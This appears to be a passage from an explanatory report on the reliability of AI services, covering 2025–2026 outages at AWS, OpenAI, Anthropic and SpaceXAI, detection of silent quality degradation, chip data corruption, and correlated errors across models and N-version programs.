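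That night one Enactor was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but before it published the plan, another Enactor published a much newer one, which the slow Enactor then overwrote. The other Enactor's routine clean-up of old plans then deleted the plan that was now in use. This left DynamoDB's address entry empty, in a state that none of the three Enactors could repair. Although the Enactors ran in separate zones, they all wrote to the same record.

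Engineers restored the addresses by 2:25 am, a little over two and a half hours after the start, but the wider outage lasted until 2:20 pm. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost track of many of them, and it collapsed while working through the backlog, as a server does in a retry storm. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, but customers had trouble starting new ones for 14 hours. Customers who had followed the static stability advice already had the servers they needed.

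Automatic failover then removed capacity that was working. The health-checking system for Amazon's load balancers put new servers into service before their network settings had arrived, so checks failed on healthy equipment. The load balancers took that equipment out of service, put it back when the next check passed, and took it out again. This switching overloaded the health-checking system, which triggered automatic failover away from whole zones. At 9:36 am engineers turned off automatic failover, and the connection errors stopped. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove during automatic failover.

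Customers could mostly rely on other regions. Those who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables elsewhere could go on using them, though updates to and from Virginia lagged. But some functions in other regions depended on Virginia. Amazon's data-analysis service, Redshift, looked up certain users' permissions there, so for an hour and a half those users could not run queries in any region. The customer support site moved to another region as designed, but then locked out legitimate customers. It was built to bypass an account-data system if that system stopped responding (a fail-stop fault), but the system instead responded with invalid data, which is closer to a Byzantine fault.

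Regions can also fail together because they share a supplier. On 23 July 2026, maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers affected more network devices than intended and disrupted traffic into and out of one region. OpenAI began moving traffic away about an hour later, and service recovered at 11:16 am. Then the provider's automatic defence against floods of malicious traffic switched on in other regions and dropped OpenAI's traffic there, which prolonged the disruption until 2:26 pm. OpenAI doesn't say what triggered the defence. Traffic that moves or returns all at once can resemble an attack, so the recovery may have triggered it.

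Two days later an incompatible configuration broke sign-in and other functions across ChatGPT, OpenAI's API and its coding tool, Codex. Engineers rolled it back within an hour. OpenAI explains that a bug in the deployment system kept their block on the configuration from working, so an automated deployment applied it again and caused a second outage. A separate region would not have protected the services if the same automation deployed to it.

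### The morning of 3 September 2026

Some businesses keep a second AI provider in reserve because one company's bad configuration doesn't reach another company's servers. But on 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at overlapping times.

All times in the table below are in Pacific Time, and most come from the companies' status notices. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported the notice times for Grok, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces those for Claude. For OpenAI, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reported when the routing error began and ended, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) records when the company closed the incident. The last column shows when complaints from American users peaked on the tracking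 site Downdetector, according to Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme*.

| Service | Errors began | Errors ended | Company's explanation | Peak of complaints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | About 6:25 | 9:16 | Infrastructure issue | 1,417 at 7:56 |
| Grok | 6:30 | About 10:05 | Outage at Memphis computing centre | About 1,400 at 6:45 |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 | Routing fixed 8:17, incident closed 9:55 | Routing error | Nearly 38,000 at about 8:00 |
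| Gemini | No confirmed outage | | | About 435 at 8:03 |

Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, counted 93 minutes in which all three services had problems. This matches the time from 7:43, when ChatGPT's errors began, to 9:16, when Claude's ended. The count may overstate the overlap, because OpenAI fixed the routing error after 34 minutes. OpenAI's status page later recorded a second period of errors, but the reported times don't show how much of it fell before 9:16.

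Claude and Grok have the clearest link. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" for the Memphis outage without naming them. Anthropic is one of its tenants, and ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* says that Anthropic signed a deal to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis. The two services began to fail within minutes of each other. A shared cause is therefore plausible, but neither company has confirmed one, and SpaceXAI did not say which of its buildings had failed. Anthropic also uses machines from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which may be why all but two of its models had recovered by 8:25, more than an hour and a half before Grok.

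No one has confirmed a cause common to all three companies. Early speculation centred on a cloud or network provider, but ITPro found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no cloud outages that day, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were running normally.

Some users on X suggested instead that people who couldn't reach Claude or Grok moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. This fits the order of events, since ChatGPT failed last, but the delay is harder to explain. ChatGPT's errors began about 75 minutes after the others, although people who find a chatbot down can switch within minutes, and complaints about Grok had peaked by 6:45. Rising traffic on a working morning might explain some of the delay.

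At their peaks, complaints about Claude and Grok were also few, together about 7% of those about ChatGPT. If complaints are proportional to users, ChatGPT's load would have risen by only about 7% even if every Claude and Grok user had moved to it. This estimate is very rough, because complaints also depend on how badly each service failed and on who uses it. The timing of the fix is stronger evidence. OpenAI fixed the routing error at 8:17, when Grok was still down and Claude was still returning errors, so the displaced users had not yet gone back.

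OpenAI's explanation doesn't depend on extra users, because a routing error sends requests to the wrong place however many there are. The two explanations could still combine. On 14 July, according to OpenAI, a routing change concentrated ChatGPT's web traffic on a small part of the available capacity and overloaded it for 40 minutes. With traffic concentrated like that, even a modest influx of users could do harm. Given the reported times, though, spillover was at most a contributing factor.

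The evidence that users moved from ChatGPT to Claude and Gemini is slightly better. Complaints about Claude peaked at 7:56, an hour and a half after its trouble began, and complaints about Gemini peaked at 8:03, both within minutes of ChatGPT's peak. People may have left ChatGPT and found the alternatives slow or broken.

OpenAI's outage may still have coincided with the others by chance. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, observed that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once. Three independent outages would very rarely overlap, but if Claude and Grok shared a cause, only OpenAI's overlap with them would have to be a coincidence. OpenAI had at least three disruptions to ChatGPT in July 2026. At that rate, the chance that one begins in a given window of two and three-quarter hours is about 1%, and higher on a busy weekday morning.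 Rival services fail often enough that there are many such windows in a year.

For customers, the possible link in Memphis matters more than the puzzle about OpenAI. A business with contracts at both Anthropic and SpaceXAI would have thought it had two suppliers, but it may in effect have had only one for part of that morning. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told ITPro that businesses can't judge how concentrated their dependencies are without clearer explanations from vendors.

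A second provider also needs spare capacity. If a company with 60% of the market failed and all its customers switched, the others would have to carry two and a half times their normal load. None of them has a commercial reason to keep that many accelerators idle for a competitor's customers. Spillover could therefore be a serious risk when the largest provider fails first, even if it contributed little to the failures on 3 September.

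### More copies, more places to steal from

Every region that serves a model needs a full copy of its weights. A thief who obtains one can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Unlike an outage, the theft can't be reversed, because nobody can recall the stolen weights. Extra copies make an outage less likely, since the service goes down only if every copy fails, but they make theft more likely, since a thief needs only one. If each site had a 1% chance of a theft in a year and the sites were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 2% with two sites, 3.9% with four and 9.6% with ten.

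Weight theft at different sites can also have a shared cause. If attackers are most likely to get in through a staff account that gives access to every site, adding another site adds little risk. It adds more if the new site has weaker security or belongs to another company, because a developer that rents machines has to rely on the provider's staff and security as well as its own. Encryption protects the weights on disk, but the chips have to work on decrypted weights.

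In the example with a beta factor of a tenth, going from two regions to three saves 11 minutes of downtime a year and raises the chance of theft from 2% to 3%. Halving the shared downtime saves more than two hours a year and creates no new copies of the weights. On these figures, an operator who already has two regions gains more uptime from staged changes and separate sign-in systems than from a third copy. However, a third region cuts the spare capacity needed for static stability from 100% to 50%, which can save a large AI service thousands of accelerators. An operator could limit the risk of theft by keeping its strongest model at a few well-guarded sites and serving a weaker one elsewhere, though quality would drop somewhat after a failover.

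Laws and contracts also limit where user data may go. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area, but an operator can pair two regions inside it. A small country may have only one region, and a rule that data must stay in the country would then prevent an operator from keeping a distant copy in case of war or an earthquake. The Bahraini customers who recovered did so in other regions, and a customer who had to keep every copy in Bahrain would have had nothing to restore.

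The United States requires licences to export advanced AI chips to many countries, so an operator can't always build a full standby in the best location geographically. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* notes that the UAE had to lobby American officials for permission to buy such chips. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to take a fifth of a planned 5-gigawatt data centre complex in the country. By September 2026 it had not signed a lease, and Emirati officials were discussing putting data centres underground.

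## How can an operator tell that a model is failing while it still answers?

A standby in another region helps only if someone notices that the first region has failed. In the outages described so far, users mostly got errors or no reply, so the failures were easy to notice. But a model can also fail by giving worse answers at normal speed, with a normal status code. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* points out that if software switches providers when a request returns an error, it will log such an answer as a success and keep using the same provider.

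### Gray failure

Cloud engineers faced a version of this problem before chat models existed. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, attributed most incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud to gray failures, which the system's own monitors miss. Their model has three roles. An observer inside the system gathers evidence about its health, for example by sending probes. A reactor uses that evidence to decide whether to restart a machine or move traffic. An app is any program or person that uses the system, and it forms its own view of how well the system works. The observer and the app can agree or disagree, which gives four cases:

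| | App sees a healthy system | App sees a failing system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Observer sees a healthy system** | No failure, or a fault too small to matter yet | Gray failure: users suffer and the reactor does nothing |
| **Observer sees a failing system** | Early warning or false alarm | Ordinary failure, such as a crash: the reactor steps in |

In one Azure incident, a virtual machine lost its network connection, but the signals that showed it was running still reached the monitor by an internal route through the host machine. The monitor reported the machine as healthy until a user complained. In another incident, a storage server was nearly full, but a reporting bug meant that the program assigning data to servers didn't receive this information and kept sending it more. The server crashed and rebooted repeatedly until a failure detector retired it. This automatic recovery put more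 pressure on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way, causing a widespread outage.

Redundancy can also make gray failures worse. Suppose a request fans out into m messages, each of which passes through one of n network switches at random, and the user waits for nearly all the replies. If a switch dies, the network routes around it. If the switch only drops some messages, the network keeps using it, and the chance that a request meets that switch is

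1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

If one of four switches is faulty, a request that sends one message has a 25% chance of using it, and a request that sends 100 is almost certain to. With 32 switches, the chance for 100 messages is still 96%. Adding switches therefore barely lowers a large request's chance of using a given faulty switch, but it increases the number of switches that can fail. If each switch is in gray failure 0.1% of the time, about 0.4% of these large requests use a faulty switch when there are four switches, and about 3% do when there are 32.

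The same arithmetic applies to an AI agent that calls a model many times during one job. If one server in a hundred gives bad answers and the calls are spread at random, a job with 50 calls has about a 40% chance of reaching a bad server at least once.

Huang and colleagues recommend narrowing the gap between what the observer detects and what the app experiences. An operator can track several signs of health, send probes that imitate real use, and combine reports from many machines to find a fault that no single machine can identify. In the conference talk *Gray Failure*, Li and Huang (2024) discussed how Azure had put the idea into practice.

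These remedies work when some user can see the problem. Someone who asks a chat model about a drug interaction and gets a fluent but wrong answer may have no reason to complain. Neither the monitor nor the user detects a fault, so this silent model failure falls in the table's "no failure" cell. To find it, the operator needs evidence from another source, such as an answer known to be right or an independent judgement of the model's work.

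### What missed failures cost

Detection coverage has a large effect on downtime. Suppose each of two independent regions is down for a share u of the year, and the service detects a share c of the failures in the region that is serving users. A missed failure takes the service down until someone repairs that region. A detected failure takes it down only if the other region is down too. Leaving out the time that each failover takes, the total downtime is

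(1 − c)u + cu²

If each region is available 99.5% of the time, u is 0.5%. Perfect coverage gives the 13 minutes a year calculated earlier. At 99% coverage the total is 39 minutes, and at 90% it is about 4.6 hours, nearly all of it from missed failures. Keeping the total to about twice those 13 minutes requires 99.5% coverage.

The real totals would be higher, because repairs start late after a missed failure.

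### Who notices first

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. Customers and engineers, rather than automated monitors, found 38.3% of the AI incidents, against 13.7% of the others. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in the AI services, against 3.8% in the other services.

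AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as the others, on average (1.12 time units against 0.65; Microsoft did not disclose the length of a unit). Late or vague detection probably accounts for some of the difference. A monitor's alert often names the failing service and links to a troubleshooting guide, whereas when a customer complains, engineers may first have to work out which team should handle the problem. But AI incidents also needed more changes to code, settings and infrastructure.

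The researchers then examined a set of high-severity AI incidents in detail. In 14.5% of them, the main symptom was invalid inference, meaning the model ran without an error but produced bad output. Most of these cases involved poor answers. The rest, 3.8% of the whole set, involved content filters that let harmful material through or blocked harmless requests. A broken filter can therefore be a safety failure even while the service stays up.

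Some of the gap may come from the AI services being new rather than from their use of AI, since 45.9% of them were still in development or preview and engineers had adapted many of their monitors from tools for other kinds of service. In the later Microsoft study described above, monitors caught 74% of high-severity incidents, which may reflect improvement, but that study covered only one service. Both studies counted only failures that somebody noticed.

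### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how three bugs made Claude models give worse answers in August and early September 2025 while the service stayed up.

The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for a coming feature that would accept inputs of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing unintentionally sent more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others because the system tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

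On 25 August, engineers installed a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The setting sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, which put Thai or Chinese characters in English answers and obvious syntax errors in code. This token corruption affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers rolled the change back.

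The remaining bug involved the compiler, the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chips. To choose the next token, the software finds the most probable candidates among calculations spread over several chips. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different tokens the highest probability, and the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Engineers had worked around one form of this problem in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 they deployed what they believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround.

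The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The same prompt could work once and fail the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It rolled back the change and switched to an exact method, which was slightly less efficient.

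Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, checked some answers by hand, and used canary releases, which send a small share of traffic to the new version first. The evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A stray Thai word in an answer may not change the conclusion that a benchmark grades. Each bug also caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to have no common cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

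A canary release was also poorly suited to catching the routing error, because it compares a new version with the old one soon after release. The error stayed small for 24 days, then grew on 29 August because of a load-balancing change that nobody thought of as a change to the model. Complaints rose sharply that day, but engineers did not immediately connect them with the change.

An operator's own checks may not reveal a problem at first. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding tool, although its main product metrics and its staff's own use showed no immediate sign of a problem. The team found several small causes, including a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence and affected less than 0.25% of sessions. When deliberate changes made Claude Code worse in spring 2026, neither evaluations nor internal use reproduced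 the problems at first, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

### How many answers an evaluation needs

An evaluation gives a model a set of questions and grades the answers. Chance alone makes the score vary, so a small decline is hard to distinguish from bad luck. Suppose an operator compares two versions with true accuracies p₁ and p₂, accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of graded answers needed from each version is about

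n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The operator needs about 15,000 answers from each version to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 89%. Smaller declines take many more answers to detect because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If an error affects 0.8% of requests and turns half of those answers from right to wrong, overall accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points. Detecting that takes about 90,000 answers from each version.

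A canary that gets 1% of a million daily requests would need nine days to collect 90,000 answers. Grading those answers is usually the tighter limit, because most live questions have no answer key.

On the same assumption, an error that affects 16% of requests lowers accuracy by eight points, and about 300 answers from each version would be enough to detect it. Sample size therefore doesn't explain why Anthropic's evaluations missed the routing error at its peak. An evaluation can detect a routing error only if its questions take the same route as users' requests. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

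Operators can also find errors that affect few requests by recording which servers produced each answer and comparing groups of servers. In the 0.8% example, accuracy on the misrouted requests would fall from 90% to about 40%, and a dozen of those answers would probably be enough to show the drop. Collecting a dozen requires grading about 1,500 requests, instead of the 90,000 needed to detect the problem from the average. But an operator who compares hundreds of groups will see some large differences by chance.

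Giving both versions the same questions can help too, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong are informative. If these make up just 3% of the questions, about 2,400 questions are enough to detect a one-point fall in accuracy. This method helps less if the model's answers vary a lot from one attempt to the next.

Frequent testing produces more false alarms. A daily test with a 5% risk of a false alarm gives about 18 a year. A stricter threshold reduces them but requires more answers to detect the same decline.

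### Probes with known answers

A check that uses fewer resources is to send the live service a few questions with known answers every few minutes. This works well for severe faults, because almost any question will expose a server that has started producing gibberish. The check can also look for particular symptoms. For example, Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters after the token corruption.

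Probes are less useful for faults that affect few requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, 100 probes have only a 55% chance of hitting it, and even then the affected answer may pass. Probes also can't detect faults confined to subjects they don't cover.

Whether a probe catches a failure also depends on how the operator grades the answer. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes an experiment that imitated hardware errors by flipping single bits in a medical language model's calculations, using 43 multiple-choice questions the model had previously answered correctly. Flips in the high-order bits, which change a number the most, altered the text in 84.9% of trials but the chosen letter in only 5.8%. A probe that checked only the letter would have missed more than 90% of the altered answers. Some of the altered texts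 may have been just as good as the originals, but a doctor who reads the explanation relies on more than the letter.

### Tests of whether the model has changed

Customers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send it requests. They can't see whether the provider has updated the model, compressed it to save money or replaced it with a cheaper one. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a statistical way to check for such changes. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same model. If they did, answers should resemble each other about as much across the two sets as within each one.

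*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper test that needs only one token of output. The test sends the letter "x" several times and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each of the most likely next tokens. It repeats this later and measures how much each token's average has changed. These numbers vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because other requests in the same batch affect the calculation. The test therefore combines the old and new results and splits them at random into two groups, many times over. If the random groups rarely differ as much as the old and new results do, the model or the equipment that runs it has probably changed.

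In trials on 290 altered copies of five small models, the test could detect a single step of further training. Running it every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared with $146 for the method in *Model Equality Testing*. Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, but they could not confirm what had happened. Two of the four providers they had asked about earlier suspected changes did not reply, and the other two would not give details.

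The test works only where the provider reveals log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, revealed them. It also can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless software update, so an operator would use it to decide when to run a more expensive evaluation.

Changes that affect only some requests are harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) tests whether a provider is secretly sending a fraction of requests to a cheaper model. It scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to raise or lower all the scores together, so the method corrects for that shift before counting the individual answers that still look out of place.

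In tests where a substitute model answered 10% of 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected the main substitutes in 33% to 100% of trials, depending on the model and settings. Two earlier methods, an adapted version of the one in *Model Equality Testing* and the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), never detected them. When the substitute's share fell to 5%, *API-TAIL*'s lowest detection rate was 9%. In one setup, it never detected an older release of the same model, even at 10%. The method also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude.

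A fault as rare as Anthropic's early routing error, which affected 0.8% of requests, would be even harder to detect. A sample of 200 requests would include fewer than two affected answers on average, and one sample in five would include none.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes identity tests on unofficial resellers of well-known models. Some resellers' answers differed measurably from those of the official models. According to the paper, a pass does not certify a reseller as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers. Passing also doesn't mean that the answers are good. A model that has given the same wrong medical advice since its release will still pass.

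### Graders and user reports

An operator can ask a model to grade live answers when there is no answer key. Chen and colleagues list three common approaches: the model judges its own answer, a second model trained on human judgements grades it, or software asks the question several times and checks whether the answers agree. They consider none of these cost-efficient or fully effective. A model that is confidently wrong may give the same wrong answer every time, and a grader may make the same mistakes as the model it grades.

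Graders are also less useful when bad answers are rare. Suppose 1% of answers are bad, and a grader catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 5.75% of all answers, and only about one in seven of those is bad. If the share of bad answers doubles to 2%, the grader still flags only 6.5%. Detecting that rise takes about 16,000 answers from before it and 16,000 from after, whereas a perfect grader would need about 2,300 from each. Since a model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, this may be practical for spotting trends. It is a poor basis for automatic failover, because false flags could take healthy servers out of service.

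User reports cover whatever people do with the service, including uses that no test designer thought of. They were essential in the Anthropic and OpenAI investigations. But some users always complain, even when a model is working properly, and Anthropic found the early reports of real problems hard to distinguish from this normal variation. Their number and persistence prompted an investigation only in late August.

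User reports are more useful when an operator can trace them. OpenAI changed the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware that produced it, and the team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. Tibo also described a search for patterns in hourly user retention. The retention patterns and evaluations on each type of hardware pointed to slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI removed.

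Customers have less information than the operator. In its first update to the status-page notice *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (27 October 2026), OpenAI did not say whether answers were slow, missing or wrong. User reports also depend on people recognising bad answers. Users are likely to notice foreign characters in an English sentence, but much less likely to notice a plausible error in a subject they know little about.

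### Chips that miscalculate

Sometimes a chip gets the arithmetic wrong without reporting an error, even though the software and the model's weights are correct. This is called silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimated that about one in 1,000 chips in Google's data centres can make such errors because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. Meta (2025) reported a similar rate of about one fault per thousand devices.

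A defective chip usually gives correct results, which makes it hard to find. Google inserted checks into training jobs on AI accelerators already known to be defective. The median chip produced about one detected error per 1,100 hours of checking, or one every 45 days. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators with 100 defective ones would produce about two errors a day. Most would probably do little harm, but a single error can spread to later calculations. Meta warned that corrupted results can bypass policies on privacy or integrity.

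Google's records for one large group of servers show how it found the defective machines:

| Method | Share of defective machines found | Machines found per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests before deployment | 12% | 479 |
| Tests after deployment | 29% | 1,099 |
| Crashes and other suspicious events | 49% | 1,886 |
| Checks built into users' software | 10% | 393 |

Each row counts only machines that the methods above it missed. Google therefore found 88% of these machines after they had entered service, and about half of them through suspicious events. A defective chip that corrupts data without causing such events is harder to catch. The percentages cover only machines that Google eventually found, so the true detection coverage is lower by an unknown amount.

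Software can check for impossible results, such as infinity or "not a number", the code a computer gives for an undefined calculation. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated permanent defects in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. The simulations produced about 25,000 cases of silent corruption and 28,000 in which the chip hung or reported an error. Only 1.01% of the corrupted values were infinite or "not a number", so the check misses nearly all of them. About half were zeros, and the rest were ordinary-looking numbers. The check may still catch more than 1% of defective chips, because one defect can corrupt many values.

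Operators therefore test their machines for faulty chips. One Meta tool tests the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance. Another runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet within days. A third looks for unusual patterns of software errors on individual processor cores, and Meta says it outperforms the testing-based methods by 41%. Even so, a chip may pass a test and fail later, because some defects appear only at certain temperatures, voltages or data values, or after months of wear.

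Running every calculation on two chips and comparing the results would catch most of these errors, but would double the number of accelerators needed. Checking only a small random sample needs far less extra hardware but catches far fewer errors. An operator that repeated 1% of the work on a second chip would catch an error from the median defective accelerator about once every 12 years.

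## Do different models make different mistakes?

A second chip can catch another chip's arithmetic errors, but not an error in the model itself, because both chips hold the same weights. Copies of a model sometimes give different answers because the software picks each token partly at random, so an operator can ask a question five times and keep the most common answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers. If the model picks the right one 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If the model is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time. Repetition therefore reduces occasional mistakes but makes habitual ones more frequent. To catch a habitual mistake, the operator needs another model that doesn't share it.

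### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers faced this problem long before chat models, because every copy of a program has the same bugs. Their answer was N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting one another. All the versions run on every input, and a voter returns the majority's output. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and they fail independently, two or more will fail on about three inputs in a million.

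Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether versions fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work and gave each 15 worked examples. They accepted a program only after it had passed 200 random tests, with a different set for each program. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

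Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. In the tests, this happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of them eight programs failed together.

Students at different universities had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. Others, checking whether three points lay on a straight line, tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people go wrong in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to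 debug. They warned that the result might not extend to other programs.

### Why hard questions defeat everyone

A theory of such failures already existed. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on it. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

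P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty, a measure of how much it differs between inputs. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, joint failures are more common than p², even if the programmers never meet and have nothing in common.

The same excess can be expressed as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if two models err independently and 1 if they always err together. For two models that each err with probability p,

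P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two models are each wrong on 5% of questions and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 2.6%, about ten times as many, and when one model errs, the other also errs more than half the time. The correlation plays much the same role here as the beta factor does for regions.

Uneven difficulty also affects voting. In the table below, every model is wrong on 5% of all questions but errs only on hard ones. On any given hard question, the models err independently. Each question has two possible answers, so models that are wrong all give the same answer.

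| Share of questions that are hard | Chance that a model misses a hard one | Correlation | Both of two models wrong | Majority of three wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 5% | 0 | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| 25% | 20% | 0.16 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 0.47 | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| 6.25% | 80% | 0.79 | 4.0% | 5.6% |

When models miss half of the hard questions, a majority vote of three is no more accurate than a single model. When they miss 80%, the vote is less accurate because the majority outvotes the occasional model that is right, and adding more voters lowers accuracy further.

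Eckhardt and Lee showed how much designers could underestimate the number of programs they need by assuming that programs fail independently. In one of their examples, a program fails on average on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, five voting programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. Because some inputs in the example are harder than others, reaching that rate would take 17 programs. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation could describe a set of programs, because the chance of a shared failure varies from one input to another.

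### Whether dependent versions still help

Hatton argued in 1997 that buying several versions of a program can be worthwhile even if they share some failures, and expected three ordinary programs, voting, to be more reliable than one excellent program built for the same money. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, checked this argument against experimental data. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the average program failed on 698 inputs in a million and the average group of three failed on 37, so voting cut failures by a factor of 19. The factor would have been about 640 if the programs had failed independently, but 19 is still a large gain.

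Hatton also expected the gain from voting to grow as the programs improved. Littlewood and colleagues simulated improvement by removing the worst of the 27 programs one at a time. The gain fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92-fold after 15. In another experiment, with 20 programs running under six sets of conditions, voting helped least where the programs were most reliable, and there it only halved failures. An operator therefore can't assume that voting will help more as models get better. *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), a later review by Littlewood and colleagues, concluded that diversity can be expected to help somewhat, but that it is hard to measure how much the failures of a particular set of versions depend on one another.

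### Shared errors among language models

Language models from different companies have different weights, but they learn from much of the same public text, and developers train them in similar ways. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how much the models' mistakes overlap, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

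For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On Helm, the models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer matched on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

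Mistakes matched more often between models from the same company or with the same basic design. They also matched more often between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. The tests may be part of the reason. Strong models are most likely to lose marks on questions that are misleading or marked with the wrong answer, and they may all choose the same option on those questions.

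This measure differs from ρ, which describes how often two models are wrong on the same question, whether or not they give the same answer. Both matter to an operator who compares answers. Suppose two models are each wrong 5% of the time, their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and they give the same answer on 60% of their shared errors. They will then give the same wrong answer to 1.6% of questions. If their errors were independent and each model chose at random among three wrong options, the figure would be 0.08%.

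Two studies from 2026 tested whether AI can make N-version programming work, since a model can write a version for far less than a team of programmers would charge. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification. They used 23 models in five coding tools and had each model write the program in three languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

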